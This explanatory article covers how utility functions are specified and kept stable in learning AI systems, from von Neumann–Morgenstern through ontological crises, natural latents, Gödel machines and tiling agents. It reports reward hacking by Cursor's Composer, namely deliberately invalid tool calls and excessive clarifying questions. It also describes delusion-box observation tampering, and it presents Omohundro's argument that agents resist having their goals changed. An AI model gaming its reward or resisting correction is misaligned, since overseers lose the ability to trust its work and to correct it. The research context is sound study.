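# Specifying and encoding utility functions in systems that keep changing

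## Utility functions, and the ways a learned system changes

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice, and artificial intelligence researchers have long used them to state a machine's purpose. The classical theory holds the outcomes, their numbers and the agent fixed. In a system that learns, all three can change during training and sometimes after release. Two bodies of work address the resulting problems: theorems about idealised agents, including agents that can rewrite their own goals, and experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

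### The expected-utility theorem

The standard definition of a utility function comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each outcome. They put four axioms on an agent's preferences. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, also likes L at least as much as N. Continuity means that if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, the agent is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

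If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function *u* from outcomes to numbers such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its *u*. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of such a function meets all four conditions.

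The proof shows how to find the numbers. If A is the best of three outcomes and C the worst, we can set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. To find *u*(B), we offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and vary *p* until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 70%, then *u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The agent will therefore choose the gamble over B if the chance of A is 80%, and keep B if it is 60%. A coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the agent will be indifferent between the toss and a gamble with an 85% chance of A. The scale is arbitrary. Setting *u*(A) = 10 and *u*(C) = −10 gives *u*(B) = 4 and leaves every choice the same.

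The theorem establishes that *u* exists, but it implies nothing about the agent's internal workings. A shopper whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions has a utility function in this sense without ever having computed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* cautiously says that the function "in some sense represents" how the individual values consequences.

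Philosophers also dispute the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, because an agent may have no view about some pairs of options. Most decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, proposed by Richard Jeffrey, that the agent could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules. The dispute matters more for a system that learns, because it will keep encountering things it has no preferences about yet.

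### Utility, reward and behaviour

Chess is an easy case because its rules define a win. A programmer can encode the goal in a few lines that score a win as 1, a draw as ½, and a loss as 0. The program has access to the whole board and the rules never change, so the test means the same thing in every game. But the program can't search most games to the end, so it also has to estimate how promising an unfinished position is. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a hand-designed evaluation that counted pieces and weighed their placement. Later programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned the estimate by playing against themselves. A bad estimate can make the program lose, but it doesn't change what counts as a win.

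The vocabulary of machine learning makes it easy to confuse utility, reward, value estimates, behaviour and objectives. Utility ranks outcomes. Reward is a signal that a training procedure computes after the system acts and uses to make some behaviour more likely. Many learning systems also have a value estimate, a learned forecast of future reward that speeds up training. Behaviour is what the system does once training has shaped it. The system's objective is whatever its choices tend to bring about, whether or not anybody has written it down. In chess, programmers can reward exactly what they care about, so these distinctions rarely matter.

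A language model starts out as a predictor of the next piece of text. In post-training, developers first train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They then score its own answers, using people's preferences or automatic checks, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The result is a very large collection of numbers, and no line of code states a goal. A developer can put an instruction such as "be honest" at the top of every conversation, but the instruction is just more input, and its effect depends on how training has set the numbers.

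Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, shows how what a reward measures can differ from what developers want. Cursor trains it on the reactions of real users through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases where this went wrong. In one, the problem involved tool calls, the requests Composer makes to read a file or run a command. The engineers at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Broken calls could never earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

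In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Composer asked more and more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until the engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases the behaviour followed the reward but was not what Cursor wanted. A system can also pursue something other than the reward. Training only favours behaviour that scores well in the situations that come up during training, and many different objectives would score equally well in those. The one the system learned may become apparent only in a new situation.

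### What can change

The most thorough kind of change is a change to the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. Learning in the strict sense is the adjustment of weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. New training tends to overwrite what earlier training put there, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. Objectives are as vulnerable to this as facts are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests sits in the same weights as its other abilities, with no barrier between them. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old training material with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation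 (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

A memory store lies outside the weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, software has saved notes from earlier conversations in a database and added some of them to the model's input. This can change the model's answers without changing its weights. Continual learning, which is learning that continues after release and persists across sessions, can happen through changes to either the weights or the memory store.

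A model's behaviour can also change with its context, which is all the text it has before it during a task: its instructions, the files it has opened, and the record of its earlier steps. Transformer puts the context capacity of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old Google model, at about 25 novels. A long context can pull behaviour away from the goal the user assigned at the start, but the effect ends with the session unless something carries it over into memory.

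Any of these changes can alter the system's world model, its picture of what exists and how things work. The meaning of a goal may then change even though nobody has edited the goal. In *The alignment stability problem* (2023), Seth Herd argues that a system that keeps learning after deployment is likely to change its understanding of its goals, even if it never deliberately changes its preferences.

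Deliberate change is the remaining possibility, and until recently it was mostly theoretical. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an openly available model with 27 billion weights edit itself. The model received its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python session in which it could change the weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The experimenters blocked all the usual training tools, so the model had to work out every new value by reasoning. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen, and fewer of its answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Smaller models from the same family did badly. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

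These gains do not yet compound. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) counted three submitted edits in the eight main sessions, one with an effect too small to be statistically significant. Each session began from the original weights, so the improvements do not stack. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes an experiment in which they could have stacked, because any edit that helped on held-out problems became part of the model, and the edited model wrote the next edit. The improved model rarely improved itself again.

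In both studies, people set the target, which was accuracy on problems with known answers. Rewriting its own weights to get better at mathematics is very different from a model choosing new goals. But the same weights also hold any dispositions the model has, so an edit that improves its mathematics could change those too.

### Bounded and readable updates

How worrying a change is depends a good deal on how far it can go and whether a person can read it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, one of a series of posts about language-model agents that learn in use, offers terms for both. Updates are unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested before release, and bounded if it can't. They are legible if a person can inspect what the system has learned, and inscrutable if not. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

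A developer can search a short file of notes in plain English for anything alarming and, if necessary, delete the file to restore the model that was tested. A LoRA adapter is just as easy to remove but much harder to read. Memory stores are not always readable either, since some designs save patterns of network activity instead of sentences. The changes made by repeatedly retraining the full weights are hard to read and, given enough rounds, hard to bound. Comparing each version with the previous one limits the size of each change, but small losses that pass each comparison can add up over a hundred rounds.

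The post's main concern is updates that are both unbounded and inscrutable. When an agent learns this way, nobody can find a changed goal by opening a text file, or remove the memories responsible once its behaviour has moved too far. The post expresses the hope that companies will not release such agents to the general public. Readable memory also has drawbacks. Files that contain everything an agent has learned are easy to copy, and a person who reads a note may still misjudge what the model will do with it.

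### Deployed systems in late 2026

Most widely used models sit near the mild end of both scales. On 19 November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described a language model as something developers train once, freeze and deploy. According to a column in Mint that year, neither the documents people give a model nor the preferences they ask it to remember enter its weights. Models in use learn through memory and context, and developers occasionally release a newly trained model. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that research, too, largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

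Opinions differ on why the weights stay frozen. The Mint columnist suspects that only safety concerns hold the laboratories back, but technical obstacles seem to matter too, since catastrophic forgetting has been hard to solve. Transformer also cites the risk of sabotage, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a bet that updating the weights may prove unnecessary. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model can hold those six months in its context without changing its weights.

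Composer is the main exception. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into reward, adjusts all the weights, tests the result, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits survived in the users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Each version is frozen while it serves users, but even the most carefully examined one may be replaced within hours, which strains the usual practice of testing a model once, before release.

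Research systems go further. Google's Titans design, which Transformer also describes, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core. The module updates its own weights during use whenever it receives surprising input.

Anyone who wants to give such a system a lasting utility function faces three questions. The first is what terms to write it in, since the system's own concepts may shift as it learns. The function could refer to what the system's sensors register, to states of its world model, or to things that people care about and the system may not represent at all. The second is where to keep the function. It could be in a separate piece of code that the system consults, in text that it reads, or spread through the same weights as everything else the system has learned. The third is how to keep the function in place once developers retrain the system, its memories accumulate, or it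 starts to edit itself.

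## When the system's picture of the world changes

The designer of a learning agent has to choose the domain of its utility function, the set of things the function scores. The domain could consist of the agent's inputs, states of the world, or states of the agent's own model, and each choice has drawbacks.

### Inputs, the world and the model

A utility function is most durable when it is defined over the system's inputs. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has unlimited computing power and considers every computable explanation of how its actions lead to its sensory data. It tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. Its goal stays defined however often it changes its theory of physics to fit the evidence, because the channel delivers the same kinds of number under every theory.

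An agent whose reward depends on its observations has a reason to take control of them. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued this in 2011 with the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out their reasoning. With the box, the agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while without it the agent earns some lower average *r*. If the agent believes the box exists with probability *P*, using it is worth at least *P*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). With *r* = 0.9, using the box is certain to be better once *P* passes about 0.91, and an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists.

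Designers usually want a utility function to score the world itself, but an agent has access to the world only through its model, so in practice the function scores states of the model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the usual form. At each step the world is in a state that the agent can't see directly. The agent's world-model includes a rule for how actions change that state, and once the agent has settled on a way of acting, the model assigns a probability to every possible trajectory τ. The utility function *u*(τ) scores each trajectory. The model may not match the world. A pizza drone with a mislabeled map, one of the paper's examples, could give the highest score to a delivery that went to the wrong house.

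A utility function defined over the model's states refers to the right sort of thing, since a designer cares about the pizza and not the drone's sensor readings. But a learning agent may replace the model that the function depends on.

### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. If the agent adopts a better ontology, its old goal may have no definite meaning in the new terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

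For example, an agent trained in classical physics might have to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers can easily define this goal in terms of the movement of atoms, because atoms are basic objects in the agent's model. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental, and the new model may not refer to them at all. Until the agent finds a way to translate its goal into the new model, it can't tell a good outcome from a bad one.

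De Blanc proposes deriving the translation from the structure of the old model, *O*₀, and the new one, *O*₁. The method applies to finite-state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, such a model takes in the agent's action *x*, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *x* and the old state, and produces an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. A matrix *T*ˣ of transition probabilities for each action and a matrix *A* of observation probabilities describe the model completely.

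The translation is a stochastic map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state *s*, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states that *s* might correspond to. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is the composition *U*∘φ, which scores *s* by its expected old utility:

(*U*∘φ)(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · *U*(*o*), summed over the old states *o*.

De Blanc chooses φ so that each model can be used to approximate the other. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, takes old states to new ones. We start in a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, use that model to predict the effect of action *x*, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should approximate *T*₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations,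 so that *A*₀φ is close to *A*₁.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an approximation *Q* is from a true distribution *P*. It is the sum of *P* · log(*P*/*Q*) over all possibilities. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as *Q* gives less probability to things that *P* makes likely. De Blanc's program adds up the divergences and adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ by hill climbing, which means making small changes for as long as they reduce the total.

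The test case is an agent that believes it is standing in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program was this one, in which each column shows how a new square divides among the old ones:

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
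|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the old goal was to stand at the right end, so that *U* = (0, 0, 0, 1). Composing *U* with φ picks out the bottom row, which gives the new utilities (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should still go to the right end, as de Blanc thinks most people would expect.

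Suppose the goal was to stand on the third of the four squares, so that *U* = (0, 0, 1, 0). The new utilities are (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent will go to the fourth square and value the third about half as much. That suits a programmer who wanted the agent next to the right end, but not one who wanted it two steps from the left end. These were the same place in the four-square corridor, so the original goal didn't have to distinguish them. The translation distinguishes them based only on how well each model predicts the other, without taking into account why the programmer wanted the third square.

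De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state, though this is much less true in the middle than at the ends. If the agent stands on the middle square of five and steps right, the new model predicts square 4 with certainty. Making the same prediction through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% on the right end and 14% on not having moved. When the true outcome is certain, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the approximation gives it, here −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. No choice of φ could make all such divergences zero, because four states can't reproduce the behaviour of five.

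De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges its limits. It assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions never change. It is computationally intractable for large ontologies, and it does not cover continuous models, so it could not handle the move from atoms to quantum physics that motivates the paper. The hill climbing also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. Depending on its random starting point, an agent could stop at a different optimum and end up with a different utility function.

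### Matching a goal to a model the agent has yet to learn

In de Blanc's setup, a programmer builds the first model by hand and can read it. Hibbard considers an agent that has to learn its model from experience, so its utility function must exist before the model does.

Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the utility function can refer directly to a model the designer supplies. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, nobody can write a model-based utility function. The physical world falls in between. The designer can write specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent can match them to structures in the model it learns.

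The agent first finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations, balancing how well *q* fits the history against how simple it is. It then computes utility from the internal states *z* that *q* might have gone through:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*), summed over the possible *z*.

Hibbard's first example shows why such an agent would refuse the delusion box. Three hidden on/off variables follow a regular cycle, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent normally observes two of the three and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model will not, since without them it would lose track of the cycle and guess less accurately. This protection depends on the environment being partly unpredictable,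 because in a deterministic one, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need its observations to guess correctly.

The designer of this agent can't know what the third variable will be called in the learned model, so the utility function refers to it by description, as the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe. This works only if the description matches the right variable. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and doesn't discuss how they work. The paper concedes that a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once, and that the match may change as the agent learns. De Blanc's problem therefore recurs at every update, and targets such as "John Smith is healthy" are much harder to identify than a square in a corridor.

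### The diamond maximiser

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond seems to have a precise physical definition, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The puzzle therefore avoids the vagueness of human values but leaves the problem of reference, which is how to make the agent's goal refer to diamond in the real world.

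A related article, *Ontology identification*, examines the obvious attempts. AIXI doesn't work because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory data. A designer knows what a prediction about the webcam means, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. Rewarding the agent for seeing diamonds would only lead it to put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

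The next attempt restricts the agent to hypotheses that a designer can read. Suppose a designer who knows about atoms but not nuclear physics builds an agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is labeled 6 and every atom has a list of its bonds, so the utility function counts the 6s bonded to four other 6s.

The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts, so its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent will try to maximise diamond in the universe outside this computer. It isn't obvious what it would do in practice, but it would have no reason to value the diamonds in our world, whose carbon isn't made of classical atoms.

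A sensible agent would decide that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along and keep pursuing the same goal. The article calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate, but only for toy models.

Even a good formula would have to settle cases that the old ontology couldn't express. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A goal that somebody wrote before learning about neutrons doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, just as "the third square" didn't settle the case of a longer corridor. The article compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how to value a creature that has only some of them.

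The article also considers partial remedies. A designer could confine the agent to models in a transparent causal language and write a search for anything that looks like diamond, such as things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, which the agent would repeat after every change of model. The agent could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or ask its programmers about doubtful cases. But it would have to find them first, and an agent that identifies its programmers as arrangements of carbon atoms might lose track of them in the same change of model.

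These problems can arise without new physics. A learning system is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it overturns quantum mechanics, and neural networks do change their internal codes during further training. In a comment on *The alignment stability problem*, Herd says the difficulty grows when a goal is spread across a network's representations, where there is no labelled 6 to count.

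### When the values belong to someone else's model

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, described a more general form of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that doesn't appear in any of the pictures, so the person ranks that world too high. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to be hidden.

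An AI can't always serve what a person values as it really is, instead of the person's estimate of it, because the thing may not exist. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example. Wentworth argues that human values take as their inputs the latent variables of human world-models, meaning the things we infer instead of sensing directly, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, and that only some of these variables correspond to something in the world. An AI that adopts the person's model to make the values well defined inherits its errors, while one that uses a better model may find that the things the person values don't appear in it. Wentworth calls the missing correspondence the pointers problem, and regards it as harder than the question of what people value.

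Another researcher, Abram Demski, replied that nobody should impose a correspondence from outside. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person who doubts this shouldn't want the AI to use that belief when applying their utility function, even if it has copied the function faithfully. People also have some experience dealing with things they valued that turned out not to exist. Demski proposes that the AI learn which ways of handling such cases people would endorse on reflection. He seems right that people's own judgment should settle the question of carbon-14 or the third square. But his proposal makes the specification more demanding, because the designer has to convey people's standards for revising their concepts as well as their values.

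### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Wentworth's essay also offers the start of a more hopeful answer. A tree is a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different world-model could learn to recognise the pattern. If the world has natural divisions that any capable learner will discover, then a goal that refers to them should survive a change of model. *An ontology of representations* argues against this optimism, which it describes as pervasive in AI safety, but agrees that alignment would be significantly easier if the optimism were correct.

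*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a precise version of this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent satisfies a condition called mediation: once you know its value, learning *X*₁ doesn't help you predict *X*₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that you can work out its value from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent.

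The proof has two halves. In the first, all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent, and redundancy makes Alice's latent part of that shared information, so Bob's latent must determine it. In the other half, Bob's latent might just be a copy of *X*₁ or of *X*₂, since either copy trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent has to be computable even from these copies, she must be able to compute it from each observable alone.

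The guarantee still holds under small violations of the two conditions. In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Unless the coin is close to fair, both batches have the same majority side. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, and the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

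Temperature is one of the paper's main examples. Every sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing more about one chunk by measuring a distant one. The problem facing de Blanc's agent may therefore be easier than it seemed. If its quantum model makes the same predictions as its old model about measurements on two parts of the gas, and accounts for everything the measurements have in common, then the quantum model determines the temperature whether or not it contains atoms.

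This argument assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions, but an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can go wrong when two agents' predictions agree only approximately. In its example, a channel carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of roughly one in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by KL divergence, yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

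Some readers replied that learning should work this way, since one short, decisive paper can rightly change a scientist's whole picture of the brain. Even if they are right, that doesn't help a utility function that refers to the old picture. The post offers a partial repair, a different construction of the latents that brings the two agents to within about 100 bits of each other on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. The general bound, however, gets worse as the number of variables grows.

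Another gap is that natural latents don't always exist. *Natural latents*, the forum post that accompanied the 2025 paper, also retracts a supporting proof because of a fatal flaw. The proof was meant to show that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, the kind in the theorem exists too. That question is still open. A commenter on the post points out that people often care about things that typical sensor data doesn't come close to determining. The happiness of a stranger is presumably one of them.

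Sam Eisenstat's newer theory, condensation, covers concepts that overlap and build on one another. In *Condensation* (2025), Demski explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Material that several answers share therefore goes in its own notebook, so that a clerk asked about fluid mechanics and population dynamics fetches the material on differential equations only once. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same answers almost as efficiently as possible, their notebooks approximately correspond. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, showed that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this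 result.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a condition under which the correspondence is one to one, roughly that no two concepts bear on nearly the same set of observations. Without that condition, a small set of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other. This would be good enough for a utility function, which could refer to three new concepts in place of an old one. Eisenstat leaves open whether the theory covers cases such as the objects in a visual scene, where a tree and its branches differ only moderately in scale. Demski adds that near-perfect condensation is sometimes impossible and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The theory also compares people who have to answer the same questions, whereas an agent that has just learned about neutrons has new questions to answer.

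In a similar result from machine-learning theory, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that hidden concepts can be recovered without assuming anything about their form, provided the classes in the dataset are diverse enough.

Whether trained networks meet conditions like these is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell warn in their post against applying their theory directly to language models. The best-known evidence for convergence comes from work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks grow more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even between models of images and models of text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that part of the apparent trend came from the way researchers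 measure similarity. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), once they corrected for this, overall similarity largely stopped growing with size. Larger models' representations increasingly matched in which items were nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between items.

The answer thus depends on what counts as agreement, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the competing criteria in a single mathematical lattice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) observes that two representations can match on one range of inputs and differ outside it. This is the most worrying observation for a utility function, because a translation that worked on everything the designers tested could still fail in a new situation, as "the third square" did when the corridor grew.

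Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. It reports that untrained models with random weights score 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained models score 0.612. The paper concludes that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently.

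*SharedSAE* (2026) is more encouraging. It builds one dictionary of internal features for four language models. For 88 of 90 selected features, a single label fitted all four models, and amplifying the same feature pushed each model towards the same concept. But the features' effects on the models' predictions were far from identical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not determine what a representation is about, a philosophical objection that applies to all of this work.

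Most of these experiments use models of text and images. An agent's utility function would more likely refer to a model of what the agent's actions do, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored. Even a reliable translation would only locate the human concept inside the system. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that the system's goals must also refer to that concept, because a system can accurately represent what people mean by "happiness" while pursuing something else.

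## Whether an agent would keep its utility function when it can rewrite itself

Even if a designer makes a goal refer to the right thing and carries it through every change in the agent's world-model, the agent may still be able to replace the goal itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe a highly intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. The program submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a reward between 0 and 1, based on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. It then discovers that, because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1. The program could use this command to get a perfect score without winning another game. According to the best-known argument on the subject,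 an intelligent agent would not use it.

### The goal-preservation argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, had built the same idea into a theoretical machine five years earlier. It has five premises:

1. The agent chooses the action with the best expected consequences, according to the utility function it has now.
2. One of its possible actions is to replace that function with another.
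3. After the replacement, its future self will choose actions according to the new function.
4. Actions chosen for the sake of the new function will usually do less well by the old one.
5. The agent can foresee all this.

If all five hold, the agent will usually reject the replacement. Someone who wants to protect a forest has the same reason to refuse a drug that would make them want to cut it down. They might be content after taking it, but they now want the forest to survive, and their contentment wouldn't help with that.

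The agent protects its utility function only because doing so helps bring about the outcomes the function favours, so the argument doesn't assume an instinct for self-preservation or a dislike of change. According to Hibbard's summary of Omohundro's essay, such agents will also try to stop other agents from corrupting their utility functions.

The fourth premise includes the word "usually" because it has exceptions. The forest's defender might do best to take the drug if a billionaire promised to save two other forests in return. An agent should also welcome a new utility function that leads to the same behaviour with less computation.

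### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) turns this argument into a rule. It describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work used formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. This second program looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Schmidhuber calls the statement to be proved a target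 theorem. When the search finds both, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, this rule doesn't make the machine take the first small improvement it finds and miss a bigger one. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the utility of leaving the code alone already includes the benefit of any better rewrite the search would find later. A rewrite with higher utility than leaving the code alone is therefore also better than waiting. The proof that justifies a rewrite has to account for everything the new program would go on to do, including its own later rewrites.

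The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it too, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. If the old function counted games won, the machine would never adopt one that scored every situation as 1, because it would then stop trying to win.

The proofs don't have to establish exact utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the faster code, whatever the total utility is. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements because it can't prove they are improvements. It will have to ignore many more because its time and memory are limited.

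Schmidhuber isn't worried by this because, he argues, humans can't do much either without proof that a rewrite is useful. That argument seems too hasty, since engineers constantly adopt changes because they did well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on tests instead of proofs.

### Tiling agents and trust in a successor's proofs

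A machine that acts only on what it can prove also has difficulty trusting a successor that does the same. Tiling agent theory studies when an agent can approve a successor of the same kind, which can approve its own successor, and so on, like tiles repeating a pattern.

The agent would like to reason that its successor will act only when it has proved that the action is good, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that whatever it does will therefore be good. If the successor uses the same proof system as the agent, the second step requires the agent to prove that its own system never proves anything false. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. A consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. To trust the successor in advance, the agent would have to prove this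 for all statements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can show that a sufficiently weaker proof system is reliable, but then each successor has to be weaker than the one before. The obstacle suggests that proofs that a rewrite is useful will be hard to find when the new program would make its own decisions by proof. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns rewrites that the machine has already proved useful.

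### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues set aside the difficulties of proof and assume that agents calculate expected utilities perfectly. They then ask whether and how such agents would choose to modify themselves.

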